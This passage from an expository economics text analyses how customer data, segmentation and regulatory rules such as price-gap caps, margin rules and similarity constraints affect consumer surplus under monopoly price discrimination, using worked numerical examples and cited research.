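One supporting claim in the 2015 paper needed a correction, but the triangle result still holds. The claim was that a segmentation with only one segment for each price can reproduce any result, even one where the seller picks prices at random. Kuwahara (2026), in *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'*, gives a counterexample in which half the customers would pay 1 dollar and half would pay 2 dollars. Charging either amount earns the same, so the seller can toss a coin to choose the price. Reproducing this would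 take two segments with the same mix of customers, which the 2015 paper's definition counts as a single segment. Kuwahara repairs the claim by making price part of what defines a segment.

### Who would choose the segmentation that is best for consumers?

A profit-seeking seller would not choose these segments. It earns 24 dollars with them, the same as it earns without any data, and would earn 36 dollars with perfect price discrimination. If it could see what each customer would pay, it would have no reason to group people who would pay 3 dollars with people who would pay 1 dollar.

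Somebody other than the seller would have to choose the segments and keep the finer data from the seller. Bergemann and colleagues imagine an internet company that knows a lot about customers and passes information on to sellers. If the company charged for the information, it would want to sell as much of it as possible. If it gave the information away to benefit consumers, perhaps because of pressure from regulators, it would want segments like those in the table. It could also remove the ties between prices with little loss to consumers. Taking one person who would pay 3 dollars out of the mixed segment makes 1 dollar the single best price there, because that price now earns 11 dollars and the higher prices earn 10 or 9.

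Under this arrangement, chance alone decides which four of the six people willing to pay 3 dollars are charged 1 dollar and which two are charged 2. Many people would find this unfair. Customers would also still have a reason to hide what they are willing to pay, since their behaviour now may affect which segment they end up in.

A company that controls information could also use it to keep prices within a range. *The Limits of Interval-Regulated Price Discrimination* (Munagala, Shen and Xu, 2024) studies platforms, such as food delivery services, that decide what sellers learn but let them set prices. Suppose the platform in the example only uses segments in which 1 or 2 dollars is among the seller's best prices, and the seller then charges that price. The six people who would pay 3 dollars always keep at least a dollar each, so consumer surplus lies between 6 and 12 and profit between 24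 and 30. Consumers as a whole can no longer do worse than under the uniform price, and they can still get their best result.

Munagala and colleagues prove that if any segmentation keeps prices within the permitted range, at least one such segmentation leaves profit the same as under a uniform price and gives consumers all the remaining welfare that the range allows. For some ranges, no such segmentation exists. For example, if half of customers would pay at most 1 dollar and the other half at most 5, no segmentation leads the seller to charge everyone 1 dollar. A platform that could set that price directly would raise consumer surplus to an average of 2 dollars per customer, whereas segmentation alone can achieve at most 50 cents.

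### What if data never reveal exactly what a customer would pay?

The triangle depends on data that can identify every customer's willingness to pay. Real customer data leave some uncertainty, which Farboodi and colleagues include in their model. A customer's "type" is everything a seller could learn about them, and each type has its own downward-sloping demand curve. The seller may know customers' types perfectly, roughly or not at all, but it never knows what an individual would pay.

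Data is monotonically bad if every additional piece harms consumers, regardless of how much the seller already knows, and monotonically good if every additional piece helps them. The classical comparison is only between a seller with no data and one with full knowledge of the types.

Example A from the classical theory shows what happens when a seller has only partial information about its customers. Adults demand 10 − p thousand tickets, students demand 6 − p thousand, and the uniform price is $4. Suppose the seller gets an unreliable signal about who is a student. It puts two thirds of the students and one third of the adults in one segment, where its best price is $3.67, and everyone else in another, where its best price is $4.33. Consumer surplus falls from $20,000 to about $19,670. If the seller knew exactly who was a student, consumer surplus would fall to $17,000.

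Farboodi and colleagues separate three effects of such a split:

- **Within a type**, prices spread out. Some students now pay less than 4 dollars and others pay more, and the same is true of adults. This helps consumers, because those who see a low price buy more and those who see a high price can buy less. In the example it is worth about $110.
- **Across types**, the price cut goes mainly to students and the price rise mainly to adults. At 4 dollars there are 6,000 adult buyers and only 2,000 student buyers, so this costs consumers about $440.
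- **Price curvature** matters when the price falls by more in one segment than it rises in the other, or by less. Here both prices change by 33 cents and the effect is zero. If student demand were three times as large at every price, the same split would lower one price by 21 cents and raise the other by 30, which would hurt consumers.

In this example, further data can never help consumers, whatever the seller already knows. For a segment with a fraction μ of the adults and a fraction 1 − μ of the students, the seller's best price is 3 + 2μ dollars, and consumer surplus in thousands of dollars is 4.5 + 14μ − 6μ². The last term makes the graph of consumer surplus bend downwards. Splitting a segment replaces one point on the graph with an average of points on either side, and that average is always lower, so each split reduces consumer surplus.

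More data can also raise consumer surplus at every step. Suppose that at a price of p dollars one group demands 8 − p thousand units and the other 6 − p + 8/p thousand. The term 8/p represents buyers who spend $8,000 in total at any price, so they don't affect the price the seller chooses. The seller charges the groups $4 and $3 if it can tell them apart, and $3.50 if it cannot. The low-price group buys at least as much as the other at every price between $3 and $4, so it gains more from the price cut than the other group loses from the rise. Separate prices raise consumer surplus by about $480, and each partial step towards them also raises it.

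### When is the effect of more data certain?

With thousands of customer types, checking every possible split would be impractical. The main result of Farboodi and colleagues is that it is enough to examine two demand curves, those of the types with the lowest and highest profit-maximising prices. Data either always helps consumers or always harms them if, and only if, three conditions hold.

1. At the price that is most profitable for any one type, some but not all customers of every other type would buy.
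2. Between the lowest and highest of these prices, every type's demand is a weighted sum of the two extreme demand curves.
3. For a market made up of only the two extreme types, the effect always has that sign.

A group with demand 8 − p, for instance, meets the second condition in example A because its demand is half of adult demand plus half of student demand. The conditions don't depend on how many customers of each type there are, so a regulator who knows the demand curves doesn't need those numbers.

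The test is simpler for the scaled and shifted demand curves mentioned earlier, where each type's demand is a × D(p) + b. The curve D is the same for all types, while a and b vary. The exact condition on tails is that willingness to pay along D has a log-concave distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the density never bends upwards. If this and the first condition above hold, every additional piece of data lowers both consumer surplus and total welfare.

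This family is narrow because b adds the same number of sales at every price. It generally leaves out groups whose willingness to pay differs by a fixed number of dollars. Cowan found that separate prices raise total welfare in that case when demand is logistic. The family also excludes pairs of curves with different shapes, such as the straight line and the exponential curve in example C, where consumers gained from separate prices.

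The condition for every additional piece of data to lower total welfare is stricter than the condition for full separation to lower it. When each group has constant elasticity, Aguirre and colleagues found that full separation lowers total welfare if the elasticities differ by one or less. Farboodi and colleagues show that every additional piece of data lowers it only if the elasticities differ by a half or less. When the difference is between a half and one, total welfare is lower under full separation than under a uniform price, but some partial information would still raise it.

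Whether more data harm consumers also depends on how well the data predict individual behaviour. Suppose demand is (10 − p)^c among adults and (6 − p)^c among students. With c = 1 these are the straight lines of example A. A smaller c means that more people in each group would pay close to the group's maximum, so knowing someone's group reveals more about what they would pay. More data always harm consumers if c is at least two thirds. Below that, the best price for adults is more than any student would pay, and the first condition fails. Some splits then help consumers by bringing students into the market, while others still harm consumers.

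Consumers still have reason to worry about very accurate predictions. As c approaches zero, each group comes to consist of people who would all pay the same amount, and a seller who can tell the groups apart takes nearly all of the surplus. Consumers could gain if the seller had some partial information, as in the 1-2-3 example, but the seller would prefer full information.

### What if the seller also varies quality?

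Streaming services and airlines sell several versions of a product and can offer a different menu to each customer segment. *Screening and Segmenting* (Bergemann, Heumann and Wang, 2026) studies a monopolist that does both.

Suppose a video service can choose any quality q, which costs it q²/2 dollars per customer. Fifty customers value each unit of quality at 1 dollar and fifty at 2 dollars. If the service can't divide them into segments, it earns the most by selling only quality 2, at 4 dollars. The first fifty buy nothing and the others keep no surplus. A cheaper version would bring in new customers, but customers who now pay 4 dollars would switch to it unless the service cut the price of the better version.

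If the seller puts all 50 low-value customers in a segment with 25 of the high-value customers, it has less to lose from high-value customers switching to a cheaper version. In that segment, it therefore adds a version of quality 0.5 for 50 cents and cuts the price of quality 2 to 3.50 dollars, which leaves the 25 high-value customers 50 cents better off each. The other 25 high-value customers, in their own segment, still pay 4 dollars for quality 2. The seller's total profit rises from 100 to 106.25 dollars.

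More generally, in the segmentation that is best for consumers, people with the same valuation get the same quality in every segment, though they may pay different prices for it. If demand and the seller's supply curve are both log-concave, the menus for different segments only need to differ by a fixed fee.

In other markets no segmentation can help consumers. If high-value customers made up a third of the market or less, the seller would already offer the others a reasonable version, and any regrouping would leave consumers no better off, even though low-value customers would still get a lower quality than would maximise total welfare. For log-concave demand and supply, the general test in *Screening and Segmenting* is whether demand is elastic enough compared with supply. With a cost of q²/2, the elasticity of demand must be at least 2 at the lowest valuation in the market. If valuations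 are spread evenly from 10 dollars to a maximum of 15 dollars or less, for example, every segmentation harms consumers.

The full triangle is also harder to reach when a seller has several products. *The Limits of Multi-Product Price Discrimination* (Haghpanah and Siegel, 2021) shows that, for a given set of customer types, the seller can reach the full triangle in every market only if it would always earn the most by offering only its top product.

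### What if nobody knows the demand curve?

Drawing the triangle requires knowing how willingness to pay is distributed, and a regulator who writes one rule for many markets rarely knows that. Tekdir (2026), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination When the Market Is Unknown*, assumes only that no customer would pay more than some maximum M, and asks which results are possible for any market and any segmentation.

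If the seller earns a profit of π per potential customer and no customer would pay more than M, consumer surplus per potential customer is at most π × ln(M/π). This limit never exceeds M/e, or about 37 per cent of M. For a concert with 10,000 potential viewers, none of whom would pay more than 10 dollars, consumer surplus cannot exceed about 36,800 dollars. If the seller's profit is 25,000 dollars, the limit is about 34,700 dollars. The best segmentation of the original concert market gives consumers 25,000 dollars at the same profit.

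A market can reach this limit without any data on individuals. Suppose everyone would pay at least 2.50 dollars, half would pay 5 and a quarter would pay 10, with the share of willing buyers inversely proportional to the price across this range. Every price from 2.50 to 10 dollars earns the seller 25 thousand dollars, so it loses nothing by charging 2.50 and selling to everyone. Tekdir concludes that a limit on consumer surplus that holds in every market depends mostly on who the buyers could be, and much less on what the seller knows about them. The lower limit is always zero, so a regulator who knows only the range of valuations cannot tell whether a given use of data helps or harms consumers.

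### What can a regulator do without seeing the firm's data?

Farboodi and colleagues consider a regulator that can allow or forbid further data collection but cannot check what the firm already knows. A cautious regulator allows collection only if data are monotonically good, while a more permissive one forbids it only if data are monotonically bad.

Where data are monotonically bad, partial bans also help consumers. A ban on using location, for example, makes the segmentation coarser even if the seller keeps its customers' purchase histories and device data. To apply this result, a regulator only has to study demand and establish whether customers with low willingness to pay still buy at the prices the seller would charge everyone else, and whether the groups' demand curves have similar shapes. Where some groups would drop out, a partial ban is not guaranteed to help, and banning one kind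 of data may hurt the people who were getting a lower price because of it.

A firm that chooses its own segments will normally use all its data, so the triangle is not a forecast. The large gains for consumers in the 1-2-3 example, and many of those in *Screening and Segmenting*, require someone other than the seller to decide what the seller learns. An argument that personalised pricing could benefit consumers is much weaker if the seller controls the data.

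Profit alone is also poor evidence of harm. In the 1-2-3 example, if the seller's profit stayed at 24 dollars after it began using data, a regulator could not tell from that whether consumer surplus had doubled or disappeared. Sales would help, since 18 people buy in the best case for consumers, 12 under the uniform price and nine in the worst case. But 18 people also buy under perfect price discrimination, when profit is 36 dollars and consumers keep nothing, so the regulator would need both profit and sales.

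## When does a rule that similar customers pay similar prices help consumers?

Das and colleagues state the rule as an inequality. For any two segments with features x_i and x_j, the prices p_i and p_j must satisfy

|p_i − p_j| ≤ α × d(x_i, x_j).

The function d measures the distance between the two sets of features, and the constant α converts distance into money. If adults and students are 2 units apart and α is 50 cents per unit, their prices may differ by at most 1 dollar. Setting α to zero forces the seller to charge everyone the same price, while a large enough α leaves the seller free to discriminate.

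Computer scientists call this kind of requirement individual fairness. Cynthia Dwork and four co-authors proposed it in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012) as a rule that automated decisions should treat people similarly if they are similar for the purpose of the decision. Das and colleagues apply the idea to prices.

With only two groups there is only one distance, so the similarity constraint is a cap of δ = α × d on the price gap. Economists have long used such caps as a step in proofs. To compare a uniform price with free discrimination, Aguirre and colleagues gradually widened the permitted price difference, and the prices at the steps in between are those that a similarity constraint would produce. They took the method from Schmalensee and Thomas Holmes, and they note that Wassily Leontief had used it in 1940. Vickers (2020), in *Direct Welfare Analysis of Relative Price Regulation*,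 treats limits on price differences as policies in their own right, with a ban on discrimination as a special case.

With three or more groups, Aguirre and colleagues limit a weighted sum of all the price differences in their proof, whereas a similarity constraint limits the difference between each pair of groups separately. The results below are for two groups unless stated otherwise.

### How the seller responds to a cap

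Suppose the cap is smaller than the price gap the seller would choose without it, and both groups keep buying. The seller makes the gap as wide as the cap allows, so it only has to decide how high to set the two prices. Let π_L and π_H be the profit from the low-price and high-price groups, and let q_L and q_H be the quantities they buy. Assume each profit curve bends downwards at every price. The size of its second derivative, |π″|, measures how sharply it bends.

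1. The seller raises or lowers both prices together until a further cent would gain as much profit from one group as it loses from the other. In symbols, π_L′(p_L) + π_H′(p_L + δ) = 0.
2. If the regulator loosens the cap slightly, the low price falls and the high price rises. The two changes are in the ratio 1/|π_L″| to 1/|π_H″|, so the price moves less in the group whose profit curve bends more sharply.
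3. A small price change alters a group's surplus by its sales times the change. The low-price group's gain and the high-price group's loss are therefore in the ratio q_L/|π_L″| to q_H/|π_H″|.

Loosening the cap raises consumer surplus exactly when q/|π″| is larger in the low-price group than in the high-price group, and tightening it does so exactly when the reverse is true.

For straight-line demand, q/|π″| is half the difference between the highest willingness to pay in the group and the price, whatever the group's size. In example A, it is 2.5 for adults, who pay 5 dollars without a cap, and 1.5 for students, who pay 3 dollars. A tighter cap lowers the adult price and raises the student price, which widens the gap between the two numbers. So for any two groups with straight-line demand and the same unit cost, each tightening of the cap raises consumer surplus as long as both groups still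 buy.

### A test for a mild cap

When a seller sets prices freely, q/|π″| equals the margin multiplied by pass-through. A slight cap therefore helps consumers if the margin multiplied by pass-through is larger in the high-price group. The table applies this test to examples A, B and C, and to the concert seller who charged television viewers 6 dollars and phone viewers 3 dollars.

| Example | Margin × pass-through, high-price group | Margin × pass-through, low-price group | Effect of a slight cap on consumer surplus |
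|---|---|---|---|
| A: adults and students | 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | Rises |
| B: adults and schoolchildren | 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | Rises |
| C: adults and viewers abroad | 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 | 4 × 1 = 4 | Falls |
| Television and phone | 6 × 0 = 0 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | Falls |

Pass-through is zero for television viewers, meaning that a small increase in cost would not change their price of 6 dollars. All of them buy at that price, and some would stop buying if it were any higher.

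Aguirre and colleagues use the same product to judge total welfare. The two tests give the same result for a cap that narrows the price gap only slightly, because profit peaks at the prices the seller would choose without a cap, so a small move away from them costs the seller almost nothing. In example A, narrowing the gap from $2 to $1.90 gains consumers about $102 and costs the seller $5.

A regulator could apply the test without estimating the whole demand curve. Aguirre and colleagues suggest estimating pass-through from how a monopolist's price has moved with its marginal cost. The regulator would also need the seller's prices and costs for each group, and the result would apply only to a mild cap.

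At the other extreme, where a cap of zero is loosened slightly, the comparison of q/|π″| is closely related to Cowan's condition for consumer surplus. The two are identical for straight-line demands but can differ for curved ones, because Cowan's proof gradually loosens a limit on quantities instead of a limit on the price gap. In example C, q/|π″| at the uniform price is 4.57 for viewers abroad, while the equivalent figure in Cowan's condition is 4. Both are well above the adults' 2.75, so the two comparisons agree. But Cowan's condition concerns a move from a uniform price to unrestricted prices, so in general it does not settle what a partial cap on the price gap would do.

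### The examples under a cap

The table shows the seller's most profitable response to different caps. Surplus is again in thousands of dollars, and some totals do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Example and cap | Prices (high / low) | Surplus of high-price group | Surplus of low-price group | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, no limit | 5 / 3 | 12.5 | 4.5 | 17 |
| A, 1 dollar | 4.50 / 3.50 | 15.1 | 3.1 | 18.3 |
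| A, uniform price | 4 / 4 | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| B, no limit | 5 / 2 | 12.5 | 2 | 14.5 |
| B, 1 dollar | 4 / 3 | 18 | 0.5 | 18.5 |
| B, 20 cents | 3.60 / 3.40 | 20.5 | 0.2 | 20.7 |
| B, uniform price | 5 / 5 | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 |
| C, no limit | 5 / 4 | 12.5 | 36.3 | 48.8 |
| C, 50 cents | 4.74 / 4.24 | 13.8 | 34.1 | 48.0 |
| C, uniform price | 4.50 / 4.50 | 15.1 | 32.0 | 47.1 |

In example A, a cap of δ leads to prices of 4 + δ/2 for adults and 4 − δ/2 for students. Consumer surplus is 20 − 2δ + δ²/4, which rises steadily as δ falls from 2 to zero. In example C, each tightening of the cap lowers consumer surplus, because viewers abroad have the higher q/|π″| at every gap between zero and 1 dollar, so they lose more than adults gain.

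Example B follows the same pattern as Example A until the cap becomes very tight. While both groups buy, prices are 3.5 + δ/2 and 3.5 − δ/2, and consumer surplus is 21.25 − 3δ + δ²/4. But the seller can always earn 25 thousand dollars by charging adults 5 dollars and selling nothing to children. Selling to both groups earns more only if δ is above 3 − 2√2, or about 17 cents. Consumer surplus is highest just above this point, at about 20.7.

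When the price difference is capped at 18 cents, adults pay $3.59 and children pay $3.41. If the regulator tightened the cap to 17 cents, the adult price would jump to $5, children would stop buying, and consumers would lose about $8,200. Adults benefit from every earlier tightening, but this one would leave them no better off than with no rule.

A regulator can avoid this risk without knowing how large the groups are. Without a cap, the seller would charge adults 5 dollars, and the most any child would pay is 4. If the cap lets the two prices differ by 1 dollar or more, the seller can keep its adult price close to 5 and still sell to some children, so it never gains by dropping them, even if there are very few. In example A, no cap is too tight, because the seller never drops the students.

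### Who gains from the cap?

In all three examples, a cap helps the high-price group and hurts the low-price group, because the seller narrows the gap by lowering the high price and raising the low one. Under a 1 dollar cap, adults gain 2.6 and students lose 1.4 in example A, while adults gain 5.5 and children lose 1.5 in example B. A rule that raises total consumer surplus can still harm the customers who had been getting a discount.

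Whether that is acceptable depends on who is in each group. In example A, a regulator would reject the cap if it valued a dollar for students at more than about 1.9 dollars for adults. In example B, the threshold for children is about 3.7 dollars. If the low-price group is poorer, as it may be with student discounts, a cap moves money from poorer customers to richer ones. But at Staples, lower-income customers paid more on average, so a cap on that price gap might have helped them.

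### Can a partial limit be worse than none and worse than a ban?

A cap can leave consumers worse off than either free pricing or a uniform price. In the television and phone example, a ban left consumer surplus at 12.5, while a 2 dollar cap lowered it to 10. A tighter cap of 1 dollar lowers it further, to 8.5, because the seller keeps the television price at 6 and raises the phone price to 5. The television price starts to fall, and consumer surplus starts to recover, only when the cap goes below 1 dollar.

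In this example, consumers as a whole do equally well under free pricing and a ban, but every cap in between harms them. A regulator that compared only those two options would miss this harm. Its best choice would be either free pricing or a ban, depending on whether it cares more about television or phone viewers.

Total welfare can also rise at first and then fall as the cap on the price gap loosens. Aguirre and colleagues find this pattern when both groups have constant elasticity. Some discrimination then gives higher total welfare than none, but an unrestricted seller discriminates too much. They add that the gap at which total welfare peaks would be hard to find in practice.

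### Limits on a seller that knows what everyone would pay

The examples so far start from a seller that can only tell two groups apart. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Instruments for Fair Personalized Pricing*, start from perfect price discrimination, where consumers have no surplus to lose. They study two caps that ignore customers' features:

- A **range cap** limits the difference between the highest and lowest price to ε.
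- A **ratio cap** limits the highest margin to γ times the lowest margin. With no marginal cost, this is the ratio of the two prices.

Under either cap, the seller picks a lowest and a highest price. It charges each buyer the most they would pay, up to the highest price. Anyone who would pay less than the lowest price does not buy. Only customers who would pay more than the highest price keep any surplus, so consumers gain from a cap exactly when it lowers the highest price.

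If willingness to pay is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a cap limits the gap between the highest and lowest prices to ε, the most profitable lowest and highest prices are (1 − ε)/2 and (1 + ε)/2. Average consumer surplus is then (1 − ε)²/8. It rises from zero under perfect discrimination to 1/8 under a uniform price. The next table converts this to the original concert example.

| Range cap | Lowest and highest price | Buyers | Consumer surplus | Total welfare |
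|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 10 | 10,000 | 0 | 50 |
| 5 dollars | 2.50 to 7.50 | 7,500 | 3.1 | 46.9 |
| 2 dollars | 4 to 6 | 6,000 | 8 | 42 |
| Uniform price | 5 | 5,000 | 12.5 | 37.5 |

Each time the rule is tightened, some customers with low willingness to pay stop buying, and total welfare falls. These customers lose no surplus, because they had been paying the most they were willing to pay. In examples A, B and C, by contrast, the low-price group had some surplus and lost part of it. Real sellers cannot predict willingness to pay exactly, so people who get low prices usually have some surplus to lose.

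The same ratio cap can apply to both cheap and expensive goods, but it also gives the seller a reason to raise its lowest price, because doing so allows a wider gap between prices. Under the $2 range cap, the highest price is 1.5 times the lowest. If the law instead set a ratio cap of 1.5, the concert seller would charge between $4.62 and $6.92, and consumer surplus would be only $4,700 instead of $8,000. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that if a range cap and a ratio cap give consumers the same surplus, profit and total welfare are at least as high under the range cap.

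The result that a tighter range cap always helps consumers depends on a monotone hazard rate, meaning that each extra dollar on the price drives away at least as large a share of the remaining buyers as the dollar before it. Uniform, exponential and logistic distributions of willingness to pay meet this condition, but power-law distributions, in which a few customers would pay far more than the rest, do not.

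One of the power-law distributions that Xu and colleagues simulate can be scaled so that the share of customers who would pay at least p dollars is 1/(1 + p/10)². The seller's most profitable uniform price is then $10, at which a quarter of customers buy and consumer surplus averages $5 per potential customer. If the gap between the highest and lowest prices is capped at $3.37, the seller charges between $5 and $8.37, and consumer surplus averages $5.44. Every buyer pays less than under a uniform price. A seller restricted to one price targets the few customers who would pay a lot. Allowing a narrow range lets it also earn more from other customers, which makes it worthwhile to lower the whole range. In this market, any range cap below about $7.64 is better for consumers than a ban on price differences.

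Xu and colleagues prove that even for such distributions, tightening a loose range cap helps consumers at least until the cap falls to a certain level, which is never more than twice the uniform price. Tightening a ratio cap helps consumers whatever the cap's starting level if the distribution meets a weaker condition, which many power-law distributions also meet.

They also computed the effects of both caps for four products: Coca-Cola on a German beach, cake on a ferry, a vaccine in Sweden and car loans in the United States. Tighter caps raised consumer surplus in each case. These results are limited evidence of how often the condition holds, because they used logistic models of demand for all four products. For Coca-Cola and the cake, the fitted curve meets the condition whatever the data.

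### Rules that also affect the level of prices

Example C goes badly for consumers because a cap on price differences still lets the seller choose the level of prices. A regulator that also fixes the level can do better. Cowan (2018), in *Regulating monopoly price discrimination*, considers requiring the seller to take the same margin on every sale, equal to the sales-weighted average of the margins it would choose without regulation. He shows that this always raises consumer surplus, although total sales fall.

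In example C, a seller free to set its own prices charges adults $5 and viewers abroad $4. If it must instead charge everyone the sales-weighted average of these prices, about $4.36, consumer surplus is $49,100, compared with $48,800 when the seller is free and $47,100 when it must charge a uniform price but can choose what that price is. If all customers bought exactly what they had bought before, adults would save as much as viewers abroad would pay extra. Because adults can buy more at the new price and viewers abroad can buy less, customers are better off overall. Viewers abroad still lose, as their surplus falls from $36,300 to $33,200.

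Another approach is to confine all prices to a fixed interval. Munagala and colleagues study platforms that can force sellers to price within such an interval, as well as platforms that only control what sellers learn. A law imposing the same interval would have the same effect as a platform enforcing it.

In one of their examples, scaled to 100 customers, 30 would pay at most 1 dollar, 20 would pay 4, 20 would pay 5 and 30 would pay 10. The best uniform price for the seller is 10 dollars, which earns 300 dollars and leaves consumers with no surplus. If prices must be between 4 and 5 dollars, a seller without data charges everyone 4 dollars, and consumer surplus is 200 dollars. A seller that knows what everyone would pay charges 4 dollars to those who would pay 4 and 5 dollars to those who would pay more, which reduces consumer surplus to 150 dollars. Consumer surplus is therefore between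 150 and 200 dollars however much the seller knows. A platform that can only choose what the seller learns can raise consumer surplus to at most 180 dollars, because the seller could always ignore the information and charge everyone 10 dollars.

A range cap is less reliable in this market. With full data and a range cap of $1, the seller would choose prices of $4 and $5, which earn $330. If the cap were $0.30, prices of $4 and $4.30 would earn only $295, so the seller would go back to charging $10, and consumer surplus would fall to zero.

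This reliability depends on the regulator knowing the market well enough to choose the interval, and revising it when costs or demand change. A floor can also exclude customers. The 30 who would pay only 1 dollar cannot buy at any price in the interval, although they would not have bought at the uniform price either.

### What should count as similar?

Das and colleagues assume a measure of distance between customers but don't specify where it comes from. The choice of measure matters as much as α, because the limit on how differently the seller can price two customers is α times the distance between them.

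#### Distance in willingness to pay

Suppose first that the seller knows what everyone would pay and that the law measures how similar customers are by their willingness to pay. If α is one half, two people whose willingness to pay differs by $2 can face prices at most $1 apart. In the concert example, the seller earns the most by selling to everyone who would pay at least $3.33 and charging each of them $3.33 plus half of whatever more they would pay. The highest price is $6.67. Consumer surplus is $11.1 thousand, close to the $12.5 thousand under a uniform price, and total welfare is $44.4 thousand instead of $37.5 thousand.

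A range cap of $3.33 leads to the same lowest price, highest price and buyers as the similarity constraint, but consumer surplus is only $5,600 because customers in the middle of the range pay more. For example, someone willing to pay $6 pays the full $6 under the range cap, but $4.67 under the similarity constraint.

#### Distance in features

A regulator cannot observe willingness to pay, so it would have to judge how similar customers are by their features, such as location. The difference between two customers' features can be much larger or smaller than the difference in what they would pay. The rule therefore has its largest effect where a small difference in features predicts a large difference in demand. Staples charged customers less if there was a competing shop within 20 miles. A rule that measured similarity in miles would have prevented the sudden change in price between customers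 19 and 21 miles from a competitor, but would still have allowed prices to rise gradually with distance.

The rule's effect also depends on which features the distance counts. If it leaves out the customer's device, for example, two customers who differ only in their device are at distance zero and must pay the same price. For that feature, the rule works like a ban on using the data. If the formula adds up the differences over all features, each extra feature can only increase distances and loosen the rule. Suppose students and adults in example A are 1 unit apart in age and α is 1 dollar, so their prices may differ by 1 dollar. If the formula also counts their device, and they are 1 unit apart on that as well, the permitted gap doubles to 2 dollars. The seller would choose that gap anyway, so the rule no longer has any effect. A seller that could choose the formula would therefore have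 a reason to include many features.

#### Differences in cost

Customers with similar features may also cost different amounts to serve. Suppose that in each of two groups, 10 − p thousand customers buy at a price of p dollars, but serving the first group costs nothing and serving the second costs 4 dollars per customer. Without a rule, the seller charges the first group 5 dollars and the second 7, and consumer surplus is 17 thousand dollars. If the seller has to charge both groups the same price, it chooses 6 dollars, and consumer surplus falls to 16 thousand dollars. Any cap that narrows the price gap harms consumers here, because it raises the price for the group that buys more.

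A cap on the gap between margins has the opposite effect in the same market. Without a cap, the seller chooses margins of 5 and 3 dollars. If it must earn the same margin on both groups, it chooses 4 dollars, so it charges 4 and 8 dollars, and consumer surplus rises to 20. The numbers are the same as in example A because sales depend on the margin here as they did on the price there. When costs differ, a regulator should therefore compare margins, or adjust for the cost difference before comparing prices.

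Credit and insurance are the clearest cases, because the cost of serving a customer depends on that customer's risk. *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing* gives the example of US fair lending law, which requires lenders to offer the same interest rates to Black and white borrowers with the same expected cost of default. Borrowers count as similar here if they cost the lender the same, so a lender cannot charge one of them more for being willing to pay more.

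#### Chains of small steps

A rule about similar customers does little to limit price differences between customers who are far apart. Suppose eleven neighbourhoods lie along a road, each 1 unit from the next. In the first, demand is 6 − p thousand and the seller's free price is 3 dollars. Demand rises steadily to 10 − p thousand in the last, where the free price is 5 dollars, so free prices in adjacent neighbourhoods differ by only 20 cents. If α is 20 cents, the rule changes nothing, though it may look strict to anyone comparing neighbours. People at one end of the road still pay 2 dollars more than people at the other.

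Halving α to 10 cents narrows the price range to $3.50–$4.50 and raises consumer surplus from $90,200 to about $93,000. A uniform price would raise it to $96,800. The rule also applies directly to the two ends of the road, but because they are 10 units apart, it allows a price gap between them ten times the gap it allows between neighbours.

A regulator that objects to the large gap as well as to sudden jumps could add a range cap. Alternatively, it could cap the distance between customers, for example by treating any two as at most 5 units apart. With α at 10 cents, no two prices could then differ by more than 50 cents, however many small steps lay between the two customers.

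## What happens when the rule is built into a system that has to learn demand?

The results so far assume that the seller knows each group's demand curve. A real pricing system has to estimate demand from past sales, and its estimates are always somewhat wrong. These errors can lead it to charge different prices to customers who are really alike. The seller must also decide whether to apply the rule when it estimates demand or when it sets prices, and this choice may affect how well consumers do.

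### How a system learns demand, and what learning costs

A pricing system tests prices on some customers, fits a demand model to their purchases and uses the model to set prices for later customers. Suppose it quotes random prices to the first n customers, whatever their features, and then charges each later customer the price the model predicts will earn the most within any limits the rule sets.

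Computer scientists measure the cost of testing prices as regret, which is the expected revenue a system loses compared with a seller who knows demand perfectly and follows the same rule. In the concert example, the seller earns an average of $2.50 per visitor at the best price of $5, but $2.40 at a price of $4 or $6. Each visitor offered one of these test prices adds 10 cents to regret.

More tests lose more revenue now but improve later prices. With n tests, the typical error in the estimated best price shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Revenue is nearly flat around its peak, so a price that is e dollars off loses e²/10 dollars per visitor, and this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With T visitors in total, and leaving out constants, regret is roughly n + T/n. Regret is smallest when n is about √T. With that choice of n, it grows in proportion to √T, so four times as many visitors only double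 it.

Regret measures only the seller's loss. Prices of $4 and $6 cause the same regret, but consumer surplus would be $18,000 if everyone were offered $4 and $8,000 if everyone were offered $6.

### How estimation error separates similar customers

Suppose two towns have the same demand for the concert. On average, 60 in a hundred visitors would buy at $4 and 40 in a hundred at $6. The system tests each price on a hundred visitors from each town. In the first town, 60 and 40 buy, so the system sets a price of $5. In the second, 57 and 43 happen to buy, so the system estimates that each extra dollar loses only seven buyers per hundred and sets a price of $6.07. Chance differences of this size are common in samples of a hundred.

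If a rule required the same price in both towns, the system would combine the two estimates and charge $5.44. For every hundred later visitors from each town, total consumer surplus would rise from $202 to $208 and revenue from $489 to $496. Consumers and the seller both gain because the price gap came from an error.

If the towns really did differ, the effect on consumers would also depend on the shapes of their demand curves, as it does when the seller knows demand. Errors also shrink as data accumulate, and with a hundred times as many tests they would typically be a tenth as large. The rule is therefore most useful for correcting these errors when segments are small and the system has seen few customers in each.

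### Clipping prices to a band

Das and colleagues propose an algorithm that enforces the similarity constraint without requiring the full demand curves. Its inputs are each segment's best price, the revenue at that price and the segment's share of customers.

1. For each segment i, find the distance D_i to the most similar other segment.
2. Choose one central price m for the whole market.
3. Allow each segment's price to differ from m by at most αD_i/2.
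4. Keep a segment's best price if it lies within this band, and otherwise move it to the nearest edge.

The resulting prices always satisfy the rule, because two segments' prices can differ by at most αD_i/2 + αD_j/2, and neither D_i nor D_j is larger than the distance between the segments. This remains true even if the estimates of the best prices are poor, because the width of the band depends only on features.

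To choose m, the algorithm has to estimate the revenue from each segment at prices other than that segment's best one. It does this by drawing a straight line from zero revenue at the lowest possible price, v_min, up to the known peak, and another from the peak down to zero at the highest willingness to pay, v_max. It then picks the m with the highest estimated revenue.

Das and colleagues use this method to limit what they call the cost of fairness, which is the seller's revenue without the rule divided by its revenue with the rule. If D is the smallest distance between any two segments, then

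cost of fairness ≤ 2 / (1 + min{α·D/(v_max − v_min), 1}).

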